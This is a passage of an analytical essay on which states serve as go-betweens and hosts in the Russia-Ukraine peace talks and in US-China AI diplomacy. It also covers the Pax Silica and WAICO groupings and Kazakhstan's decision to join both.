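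Geneva was also a possible venue for the following round. In October an American official named Abu Dhabi and Switzerland as the options, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine-U.S.-Russia talks may be held in UAE or Switzerland* (2026). The three governments chose Abu Dhabi.

Switzerland did not change its policy between August 2022 and February 2026, so its alignment does not explain why Moscow refused it the first time and accepted it the second. From 2025, however, the Trump administration offered Moscow direct negotiations on ending the war, and Moscow wanted to take part. Switzerland's role in 2026 was also more limited. As host it only had to provide a building and security for a few days, whereas the protecting power proposed in 2022 would have dealt with Russian officials every week on behalf of a country Russia was invading.

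The war therefore makes it hard to isolate the effect of realignment. Moscow's demands, its hopes on the battlefield and its view of Washington all changed during these years, and each affected which go-betweens it would accept and for what. If Switzerland had refused to adopt the sanctions, Moscow might have accepted it as a protecting power in 2022. But Moscow also ended the OSCE's monitoring and abandoned talks that Egypt was ready to host, which suggests it wanted little help from anyone that year.

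### What the new hosts did not supply

The UAE provided the venue for the talks in Abu Dhabi, and the United States mediated. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the November talks this way, according to Meduza's *Russia, Ukraine, and the U.S. to hold peace talks in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The roles were similar in Geneva. The head of the Ukrainian delegation, Rustem Umerov, thanked the Americans for their work on the negotiations and the Swiss for organising the meeting (European Pravda, *New round of Ukraine-US-Russia peace talks begins in Switzerland*, 2026). The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, wrote that Washington had "moderated" the discussions (Aris, *Ukraine Geneva peace talks positive but make no concrete progress*, 2026).

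The Americans also wrote most of the proposals. They worked out a 20-point plan with Ukraine and suggested a free economic zone for the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that Russia demands. They proposed that the United States, Russia and Ukraine run the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant together. Neither Russia nor Ukraine liked the economic zone much, and Kyiv feared that joint management of the plant would legitimise Russia's occupation of it.

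A week before the Geneva talks, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, complained that nobody had given Moscow the 20 points, officially or unofficially, but the Kyiv Independent cites a Bloomberg report that Putin had received them in early January. Lavrov preferred an earlier American paper closer to Russian demands, so the sides arrived in Geneva with competing versions of the plan. At Dipoli in 1973, Swiss diplomats had put everyone's proposals into one document before the detailed talks started. A neutral secretariat could have done the same in 2026, though it could not have made Ukraine give up territory or Russia stop asking for it.

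The Geneva talks ended in deadlock over territory. The delegations made some technical progress in two days of meetings between Russia and the United States, Russia and Ukraine, or all three (VOV World's *Russia Ukraine talks in Geneva deadlock on territorial disputes* (2026)).

The head of the Russian delegation, Vladimir Medinsky, said that the future of European security had been a central focus of the November round, according to Xinhua's *Russia, Ukraine conclude Abu Dhabi talks with prisoner exchange* (2026). The neutrals had helped to write the text on that subject at the Helsinki conference. Officials from the European Union, NATO, Britain, France and Germany travelled to Abu Dhabi but did not sit at the main table. Medinsky said that he did not really understand their status there, though Russia would consider concrete proposals from them.

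The talks produced the agreement on prisoners. American mediators said that the two sides still differed on major issues, including territory (Rouhana, *Russia, Ukraine reach deal on prisoner swap*, 2026). Raufoglu's *Abu Dhabi Talks Advance Diplomacy, Not Peace* also found little tangible progress towards ending the war. By the end of the month Moscow hoped for another round before the new year and was again considering Abu Dhabi, but it had no date (Xinhua, *Russia hopes for new trilateral talks by year-end*, 2026).

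Supervision has been scarcer than drafting. The main exception is the grain agreement of July 2022, which let Ukraine export food from three Black Sea ports in spite of the war. Kyiv would not sign anything with Moscow, so each government signed a matching document with Turkey and the UN. Algeria had used a similar device in 1981. The agreement then worked in three steps:

1. Ukrainian pilots guided merchant ships out through mined waters.
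2. The ships followed an agreed corridor to Istanbul, where a joint centre tracked them.
3. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors boarded ships going in both directions, to make sure that they carried no weapons.

Ukraine exported almost 33 million tonnes of food in this way before Russia withdrew in July 2023. The arrangement shows that a NATO member could help to check compliance for Russia, at least when Russian inspectors were on board too. But the checks did not need a laboratory or specialised instruments. Since September 2022, both sides have relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-related body based in Vienna, for technical monitoring at the Zaporizhzhia plant.

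Nobody has replaced the OSCE's ceasefire monitors. Russia and Ukraine observed a 32-hour truce at Orthodox Easter in April 2026 and another from 9 to 11 May. During the May truce each accused the other of violations, and no monitoring mission was on the front line to establish who was right.

### Were the old go-betweens replaceable?

One reading of these years is that rivals can easily replace any go-between. Indonesia took India's place in Vietnam, and Turkey and the Gulf states replaced Geneva, Vienna and Helsinki. New candidates come forward because the role brings prestige and influence. The UAE was not an obvious successor to Switzerland in 2021, but five years later it had arranged the release of more than 8,000 people.

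The other reading is that new go-betweens could replace the old ones only because many states were still hedging between the two sides. Turkey hosted the Russian and Ukrainian foreign ministers two weeks after the invasion, five months before Moscow turned Switzerland down. It could do this because it had refused to join the sanctions and its allies had tolerated that. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had also stayed out of the sanctions. If Washington had forced Turkey and the Gulf states to apply them in 2022, there might have been no state left that both sides trusted with lists of prisoners.

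The evidence suggests that go-betweens are replaceable as hosts. Trump and Putin met in the United States in 2025. They then planned to meet in Budapest, the capital of a NATO and European Union member, but Washington cancelled the meeting. Together with the return to Geneva, these plans suggest that Moscow will meet almost anywhere if it wants to talk.

Prisoner exchanges fit the second reading better, since they need a government that can talk to both sides' security services for years. Even they are not conclusive evidence for it, because Russia and Ukraine agreed on exchanges directly in Istanbul and might have done so more often without the UAE.

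The availability of outsiders may matter most for supervising a ceasefire. If Russia and Ukraine agree to one, somebody will have to monitor a very long front line. European governments have offered to send troops, but Russia has repeatedly rejected western soldiers in Ukraine. Of the states that have hosted the talks, only Turkey has run inspections in this war, and those were of cargo ships.

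## The two AI blocs of 2026 and Kazakhstan's membership of both

After 2022 Turkey and the Gulf states could take over go-between work from the European neutrals because nobody had forced them to choose between Russia and the West. Governments may soon have to choose sides on AI. Qatar and the UAE, both go-betweens in the Ukraine war, have joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping, while Indonesia and Brazil have joined WAICO, the Chinese-led one. Kazakhstan has joined both. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning its partners against joining both groups.

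### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) is about a page long. The signatories set out five main aims:

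- to work together along the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models
- to reduce "excessive dependencies" and buy more from reliable suppliers
- to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity
- to cooperate in enforcing their own rules that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control"
- to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology

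They phrased these aims with verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The text has no deadlines, penalties or procedure for leaving. It doesn't mention China, though dumping and overcapacity are accusations Western governments usually make against China. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirements to the offer of technology.

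The membership has more than tripled since the launch:

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | The seven founders | 7 |
| By early June 2026 | Finland, Greece, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE | 15 |
| Late June 2026 | Nine, including Kazakhstan and the European Union | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Published counts of Pax Silica's signatories differ slightly. The figure of fifteen earlier members comes from the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the department announced nine new parties at its June summit. Adding Italy gives 25, the figure in both ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) and RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.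 One of the 25 is the EU, so 24 are states. The total excludes Taiwan, which takes part but has not signed, according to the Lowy Institute. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) conflicts with this count, reporting that ten countries joined in the week of the summit.

In June Washington also collected signatures for a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its 35 signatories support regulation that favours innovation and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also hope to export their "AI stack", the chips, networks and models that make up an AI system. The Pax Silica Declaration had only 25 signatories, so at least ten of the 35 had not signed it.

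At a retreat in San Francisco on 15 November, ten of the members went further and signed a second declaration, on protecting AI technology and the infrastructure behind it. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, and that the declaration covers economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology. Like the first declaration, it does not name China.

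Beijing still took the declaration as aimed at China. The next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated item on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily made the same complaint in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), and added that American companies would lose customers if China were excluded.

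Washington has put little money into any of this so far. In March the State Department announced that it intended to give $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department also invited bids, offering up to $50 million, for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would combine shipping records with AI risk assessments, so that customs officers could inspect suspicious shipments and let trusted ones through. If members adopted such a system, it would affect their trade with China much more than the declarations do, because a company could lose its trusted status over where it sent its goods.

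### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's State Council lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the organisation had 38 members.

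WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. It is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai, while Pax Silica has only declarations. WAICO's aims are broader and vaguer than Pax Silica's. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by extensive consultation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) says WAICO's objectives include widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and ethical AI.

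The Chinese government connects the organisation to a principle it calls digital sovereignty, the right of each country to choose how it develops digital technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, traces the idea to a 2023 Chinese initiative and a position paper that China took to the UN in July 2026. The principle appeals to governments that dislike American conditions on chips, but it also makes it awkward for Beijing to tell WAICO's members whom else they may work with.

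By these counts, 61 of the UN's 193 members had joined at least one of the groupings by August. The EU's signature indirectly brings in up to 23 more countries. More than a hundred still belong to neither grouping.

In the early Cold War, Sweden and Switzerland joined western economic programmes but stayed out of CoCom, which controlled exports. The Pax Silica Declaration of 2025 is more like those programmes than like CoCom, but the San Francisco text is a step towards CoCom because its signatories intend to coordinate how they protect technology. WAICO's published aims do not restrict trade with anyone. Neither grouping is quite a bloc yet, if a bloc requires commitments that limit dealings with the rival.

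### Where the hedgers and former neutrals stand

The table covers Kazakhstan and ten other states that acted as go-betweens in the past or could do so on AI. The WAICO column relies partly on RUSI's finding in October that Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO.

| State | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Through the EU's signature | Not named as a member | Not among the first ten |
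| Finland | Signed by June 2026 | No | Not among the first ten |
| Sweden | Signed by June 2026 | No | Expected to sign in November |
| Switzerland | Not named as a signatory | Not named as a member | Not among the first ten |
| India | Signed in February 2026 | No | Signed |
| Singapore | Founding signatory | No | Signed |
| UAE | Signed by June 2026 | No | Signed |
| Qatar | Signed by June 2026 | No | Signed |
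| Indonesia | No | Founding member | No |
| Brazil | No | Founding member | No |
| Kazakhstan | Signed in June 2026 | Founding member | Not among the first ten |

Of the states on the American side, Austria has the loosest position. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the European Union, and the declaration has no legal force (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Sweden is expected to sign in November, but the source for this, 金融界, is weak.

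Most of these states have moved towards the United States. The table includes three of the eight governments that wrote the test ban memorandum of 1962. India and Sweden have signed with the United States, and Brazil has signed with China. The three could hardly draft a joint compromise today as an unattached group, but they could still draft one as members of the two groupings. Their membership might even help, since each would know what its own side could accept.

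The table also shows that membership is a poor guide to a government's other ties. The Carnegie Endowment described American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology and about the UAE's work with China on AI, but both governments signed in San Francisco. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and also hosts AI meetings that people from both sides attend. In Southeast Asia only Singapore and the Philippines had signed by June, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (2026). Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei have since joined WAICO.

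### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at China's main AI conference, after Xi Jinping and before the UN secretary-general. Tokayev opened in Mandarin and argued that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

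Kazakhstan's government wants AI to make the state more efficient and to become an export industry. Oil brings in about half of the country's export earnings, and its governments have been trying to reduce that share for decades. Kazakhstan cannot make the technology it needs, so it has to buy it.

Kazakhstan's AI sector uses American chips and models, according to RUSI, a British research institute. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. Google has also agreed to run part of its cloud service from Astana. The largest project is at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city where Firebird, an American developer working with Nvidia, is to help build data centres with 100,000 processors. The planned investment is $10 billion, forty times the sum the State Department has announced for its Pax Silica fund.

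China supplies parts for several layers of the same system, though RUSI finds the full extent harder to establish. Kazakhstan therefore could not easily separate its American and Chinese technology. As a founding member of WAICO, it also gets a say in any rules the organisation writes. Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana.

Kazakhstan also has minerals to sell. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactors received that year, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also produces beryllium, tantalum and copper, and a mining company plans a plant that would make 15 tonnes of gallium a year. Kazakhstan has long practiced a form of hedging known as its "multi-vector" policy, and joining both groupings within a month was an unusually visible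 example of it.

Kazakhstan has good reason to belong to both blocs. The launch of its first supercomputer slipped because the government had to wait for an American export licence, and after that it would naturally want a second supplier. The delay also shows that Washington did not need Pax Silica to put pressure on Kazakhstan, since it could already hold up the chips.

Kazakhstan has access to officials in both blocs, and India's usefulness in 1950 began with the same kind of access. But belonging to both blocs does not in itself make Kazakhstan a go-between. It has offered to host a meeting of one bloc's organisation, not talks between the two.

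### The draft letter

Reuters reported the draft letter on 14 August 2026, citing an American official and an internal document. The undated draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes the line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and countries should choose deliberately. The draft did not name China. Kazakhstan's accession to WAICO had alarmed officials in Washington and apparently prompted the letter.

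The choice of recipients was odd, because at least ten of the 35 had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, in which governments express shared hopes about investment and innovation. They had not made the commitment that the letter would have reminded them of. The warning had no immediate effect on most of the other recipients, because Kazakhstan was the only one known to have joined both blocs. The letter was probably meant mainly to discourage others from doing the same.

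Reuters could not find out when the letter would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later The Times of Central Asia wrote that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. In September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* said Washington was signalling that membership of both blocs might not be possible.

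Whatever happened to the letter, the report of it did not make Kazakhstan choose quickly between the two groupings. According to RUSI, the country was still in both on 22 October. American business also continued. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, two Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build a data centre.

Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco in November. This could be a first penalty for joining WAICO, but the guest list may be a better explanation. The event was a retreat for "founders", and the other absentees included Finland, Greece, Norway and the Philippines, all of which had joined Pax Silica earlier and had no tie to WAICO.

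### Should Washington insist on a choice?

American officials have two main arguments for exclusivity. The first is that a Pax Silica member that also works closely with Beijing might let China get some of the advanced technology that members can access, through carelessness or under pressure. The second is that some members might free-ride. Members can share in joint AI investments, and the United States wants them to coordinate export controls in return. A country that takes the investments and keeps selling freely to China benefits from both, at the expense of members that give up Chinese business.

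The risk of chips leaking from a Kazakh data centre depends on who runs the building and who rents the processors, and Washington can set terms on both when it grants an export licence. The leakage argument is therefore weaker for chips, since the agreement a Kazakh minister signed in Shanghai does not make them easier to steal. Membership is also a limited test of that risk, because the UAE has signed nothing with WAICO but still works with China on AI.

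The worry makes more sense for information. If the new working group on technology security discusses which Chinese purchases to block, a member that also belongs to WAICO would know about the plans in advance. Pax Silica could keep such members out of that group but let them take part in the rest of its work.

Free-riding is a real problem, but Pax Silica has so far offered few benefits to free-riders. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a paper from ORF America, the American branch of an Indian research institute, finds few tangible results and warns that the grouping will lose its relevance unless partners get clear benefits. A government that gave up WAICO in 2026 would have lost a seat in a new organisation, and perhaps some Chinese goodwill, in return for a share in projects that mostly did not yet exist.

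Hedgers can also say that nobody has identified a conflict between the two memberships. The Times of Central Asia finds Washington's concern understandable, but rightly asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether any of it affects a Pax Silica project. Neither government has answered publicly, and until somebody identifies a specific conflict, the demand that Kazakhstan choose is mainly about loyalty.

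The best American argument against Kazakhstan's membership of both blocs concerns minerals. China has already used its hold on critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war, and Stanciuc points out that this makes a supplier belonging to both blocs awkward for Washington. But expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would not secure its gallium or uranium. It would more likely push the country towards neighbouring China, which Pax Silica is supposed to prevent.

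### Do the texts forbid go-between work?

The Pax Silica Declaration deals with supply chains and investment, and nothing in it prevents a signatory from hosting talks between Washington and Beijing or carrying messages between them. The AI Opportunity Statement is even less restrictive. WAICO's published principles do not prohibit either activity, and a member that helped two rivals talk could cite the UN Charter in its support.

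The draft letter concerned joining a competing initiative, so it would not have changed this directly. Its indirect effect could be larger, because a government that has just been warned about its ties with Beijing may hesitate before offering to pass on a Chinese proposal, even if no rule stops it. Switzerland lost its proposed mandate in Russia in 2022 because of how Moscow viewed its sanctions, not because of any treaty it had signed, and Beijing could come to view Pax Silica's members the same way.

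Testing is harder to reconcile with the texts. A tester of AI systems may need access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or to technical details that a company normally keeps secret. Pax Silica's members intend to help one another protect sensitive technology from "undue access", but have not defined "undue". The San Francisco text is probably stricter. According to 金融界, it defines sensitive technology to include software and technical knowledge, which could cover a laboratory's findings about an American model if the laboratory shared them with China.

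However, access is not undue, and a transfer is not unauthorised, if the United States has agreed to it. Under China's principle of digital sovereignty, a foreign laboratory would similarly need permission from Beijing or the developer to examine a Chinese model's weights, unless the developer had already published them. A tester outside both groupings would need the same permissions for any model whose weights were secret. But Washington would find it easier to refuse a Pax Silica member, and Beijing would have more reason to suspect that the member's results had gone to Washington first.

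## Singapore, India and Switzerland as hosts of AI diplomacy

A state that hosts talks needs much less from the rivals than one that tests their models, because nobody has to show it a model's weights. Singapore and India have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and both have brought Americans and Chinese together on AI. Switzerland has not signed, and in May 2024 it hosted the first official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments. The three cases help answer whether joining a grouping stops a state from hosting, and whether the hosts did anything that Washington and Beijing could not arrange themselves.

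### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore's government gathered more than 100 people from eleven countries to discuss AI safety research. Many were already in the city for a large machine-learning conference that week. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sent researchers. Academics came from MIT and Stanford, and from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

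The organisers published the result in May as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It builds on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and sorts the research into three areas:

- risk assessment, or how to measure what a system can do and what harm it might cause
- development, or how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result
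- control, or how to monitor a system once it is in use and intervene if it misbehaves

The text also gives a reason for rivals to work together. Some knowledge about safety gives a developer little competitive advantage, and everyone is better off if it is shared. The text compares AI developers to aircraft makers, which compete for orders but share information about safety.

The participants agreed on which questions deserve study, but not on any limit to what a company or government may build, which they had no authority to set. The seismologists who began meeting in Geneva in 1976 had a mandate from their governments and twenty years to design a monitoring system. The Singapore meeting was closer to the first step of such a process. Still, it produced a detailed text that scientists from both countries supported and that Singaporean officials and academics helped edit.

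Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration that December. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the summit in Washington as a discussion of investment and opportunities for companies, and noted that the declaration was non-binding. Chng Kai Fong, the senior civil servant who attended for Singapore, praised the text for stating that AI can serve the public good and that countries need to work together. The ministry's statement does not mention reducing dependence on China. Singapore seems to have wanted a share of the investment with as little diplomatic damage as possible.

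The Consensus came more than seven months before Singapore signed, so it cannot show whether signing made the country less acceptable to Chinese scientists. India is a better test because it signed in the middle of its own summit.

### India's summit and its declaration

The AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of government summits on AI that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023. President Emmanuel Macron of France, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday, which was awkward because India wanted Chinese officials to attend.

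India signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the summit on 20 February. The opposition Congress party had criticised the government when India was left out of the launch two months earlier. India also had practical reasons to join. It was building its first chip factories, and in 2025 Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets had disrupted its car industry.

The next day India released the summit's declaration, backed by more than 80 governments, including the United States and China. The text calls for wider access to AI, training for workers, energy-efficient systems, and secure, trustworthy AI. All the projects it proposes are voluntary.

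Beijing therefore endorsed an Indian text a day after India had joined the American grouping. This is fairly good evidence that joining did not disqualify India as a go-between, although Beijing gave up almost nothing by endorsing the text. Washington gave up no more than Beijing did. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government could endorse the declaration because the text imposed no rules.

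India persuaded both the United States and China to sign its summit's final statement, which France had failed to do at the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States objected to the content, and India wrote a text that avoided those objections. France's membership of NATO was probably not the problem, because Britain, also a member, had persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

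### Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and Yang Tao, a senior diplomat, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

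Switzerland provided the venue but took no part in the discussions. Nothing suggests that a different host would have kept the dialogue going. The only concrete result of that period came six months later at a summit in Lima, where Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Geneva also hosts larger meetings on AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there in July 2026, open to all member states, and Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in the city in 2027. Unlike the talks of 2024, these meetings are open to everyone, but the United States, one of the two governments that matter most, objects to the UN's role. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the scientific panel that the UN had created alongside the dialogue. Switzerland's neutrality cannot help with that, because the objection is to the UN and not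 to Geneva as a location.

### Where the trade talks met

American and Chinese officials have had little trouble finding places to meet. They held eight rounds of trade talks between May 2025 and September 2026. Euronews (2026) lists the first six host cities, from Geneva to Paris.

| Round | Place | The host's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Geneva | Neutral |
| June 2025 | London | NATO member |
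| July 2025 | Stockholm | NATO member since 2024 |
| September 2025 | Madrid | NATO member |
| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Member of the Non-Aligned Movement |
| March 2026 | Paris | NATO member |
| May 2026 | Incheon, South Korea | American ally and founding signatory of Pax Silica |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | One of the two parties |

Half of the rounds took place in European NATO states. The delegations held the Paris round at the headquarters of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China, according to Dawn's *US, Chinese economic chiefs meet to pave way for Trump-Xi summit*.

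South Korea is the best test of whether a bloc member can host talks, because it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration five months before the Chinese delegation arrived. The seventh round took place at Incheon airport, shortly before President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, *Details from China-US trade talks in ROK*, 2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, met each delegation separately (Reuters, *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He hold talks in South Korea*, 2026). Beijing evidently did not mind negotiating in a Pax Silica country. But the talks took place before Reuters reported the American draft letter against joining both groupings, and before South Korea signed the stricter San Francisco text in November.

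Third countries deserve some credit, since they hosted the first seven rounds on the list. At the time of the Geneva talks, the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% in return. Neither government would have wanted to be seen going to the other's capital to ask for relief. By September 2026 relations had improved, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, went to the United States for the eighth round. Two months later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026), the two governments' new trade council held its first meeting by video link, so it needed no host.

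A third country is therefore most useful as a venue when the rivals are on bad terms, but many countries can host, and convenience seems to have mattered more than neutrality.

### The direct dialogue on AI

The United States and China arranged to resume official talks on AI in 2026 without a go-between. Trump and Xi agreed to the talks at their Beijing summit in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By July the two governments were planning to meet in September, and Quartz (2026) named Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as head of the American delegation. These would be the first AI talks between the two governments since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

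The AI dialogue between China and the US began within their trade talks. He Lifeng, Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met in New York on 20 September (China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026)). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the next day that the teams had discussed AI. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round continued in Washington until 23 September, before Xi's state visit.

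Bessent told CNBC he hoped the talks would bring the two sides to a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報). He and his Chinese counterpart had also agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents.

After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese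 text did not use it.

In 1981, Iran and the United States needed Algeria to issue a declaration for them. For the United States and China, two separate texts were enough, even though they used different names for the subject, because the two governments agreed on what to do and neither had to hand over anything of value first.

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The 1963 hotline was actually a teletype link, and neutral states had a small part in it. American and Soviet representatives signed the agreement in Geneva, and the main cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The new channel should not need this kind of help from neutral states.

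What happened to the dialogue in November is less clear. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the administration had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) presented this as a launch, although the first session had taken place seven weeks earlier. Bessent expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to take the dialogue further. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

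Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. If his account is right, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. The Reuters report of his remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. The session may have taken place in Shenzhen as part of the leaders' visit, or it may have been postponed.

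The talks went ahead despite the competition. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with the race for better AI.

All this counts against the idea that the two governments need an outsider to bring them together. Direct talks could still end with the next quarrel if they depend on good relations between the two leaders. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the September agreements as an effort to make the relationship more durably stable through regular contact between officials. That effort is only a few months old. But a neutral host offers little protection against a breakdown, since the 2024 talks lapsed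 after a single session in a neutral city.

Each side also learns much more about the other from direct talks than it would from messages passed through a go-between such as Singapore. Former American officials told Chow that talking about AI safety gives Washington a useful view of Beijing's progress and weaknesses, and Beijing presumably learns about Washington in the same way.

### Unofficial meetings of experts

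American and Chinese experts never stopped meeting unofficially. Diplomats call such contacts "track two", and they allow participants to explore ideas without committing a government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these experts at think tanks and universities.

One of the longest-running dialogues, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in 2019 and covers AI and national security. Another, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together prominent computer scientists from China and the West. Two of its first four meetings were in NATO states (at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Venice in 2024) and two were in China (in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025).

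Geneva has also hosted such talks. In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts there in private. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. Staff from some of the leading Western developers could therefore discuss the risks of their systems with Chinese counterparts months before the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk.

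Holding these meetings in a third country has practical advantages. Chinese scientists cannot count on getting an American visa, and employees of American laboratories may worry about the security of their devices in China. Meeting in a city such as Singapore or Geneva avoids both problems, but the host does not have to be neutral, since meeting in a NATO country, in Venice for example, avoids them too.

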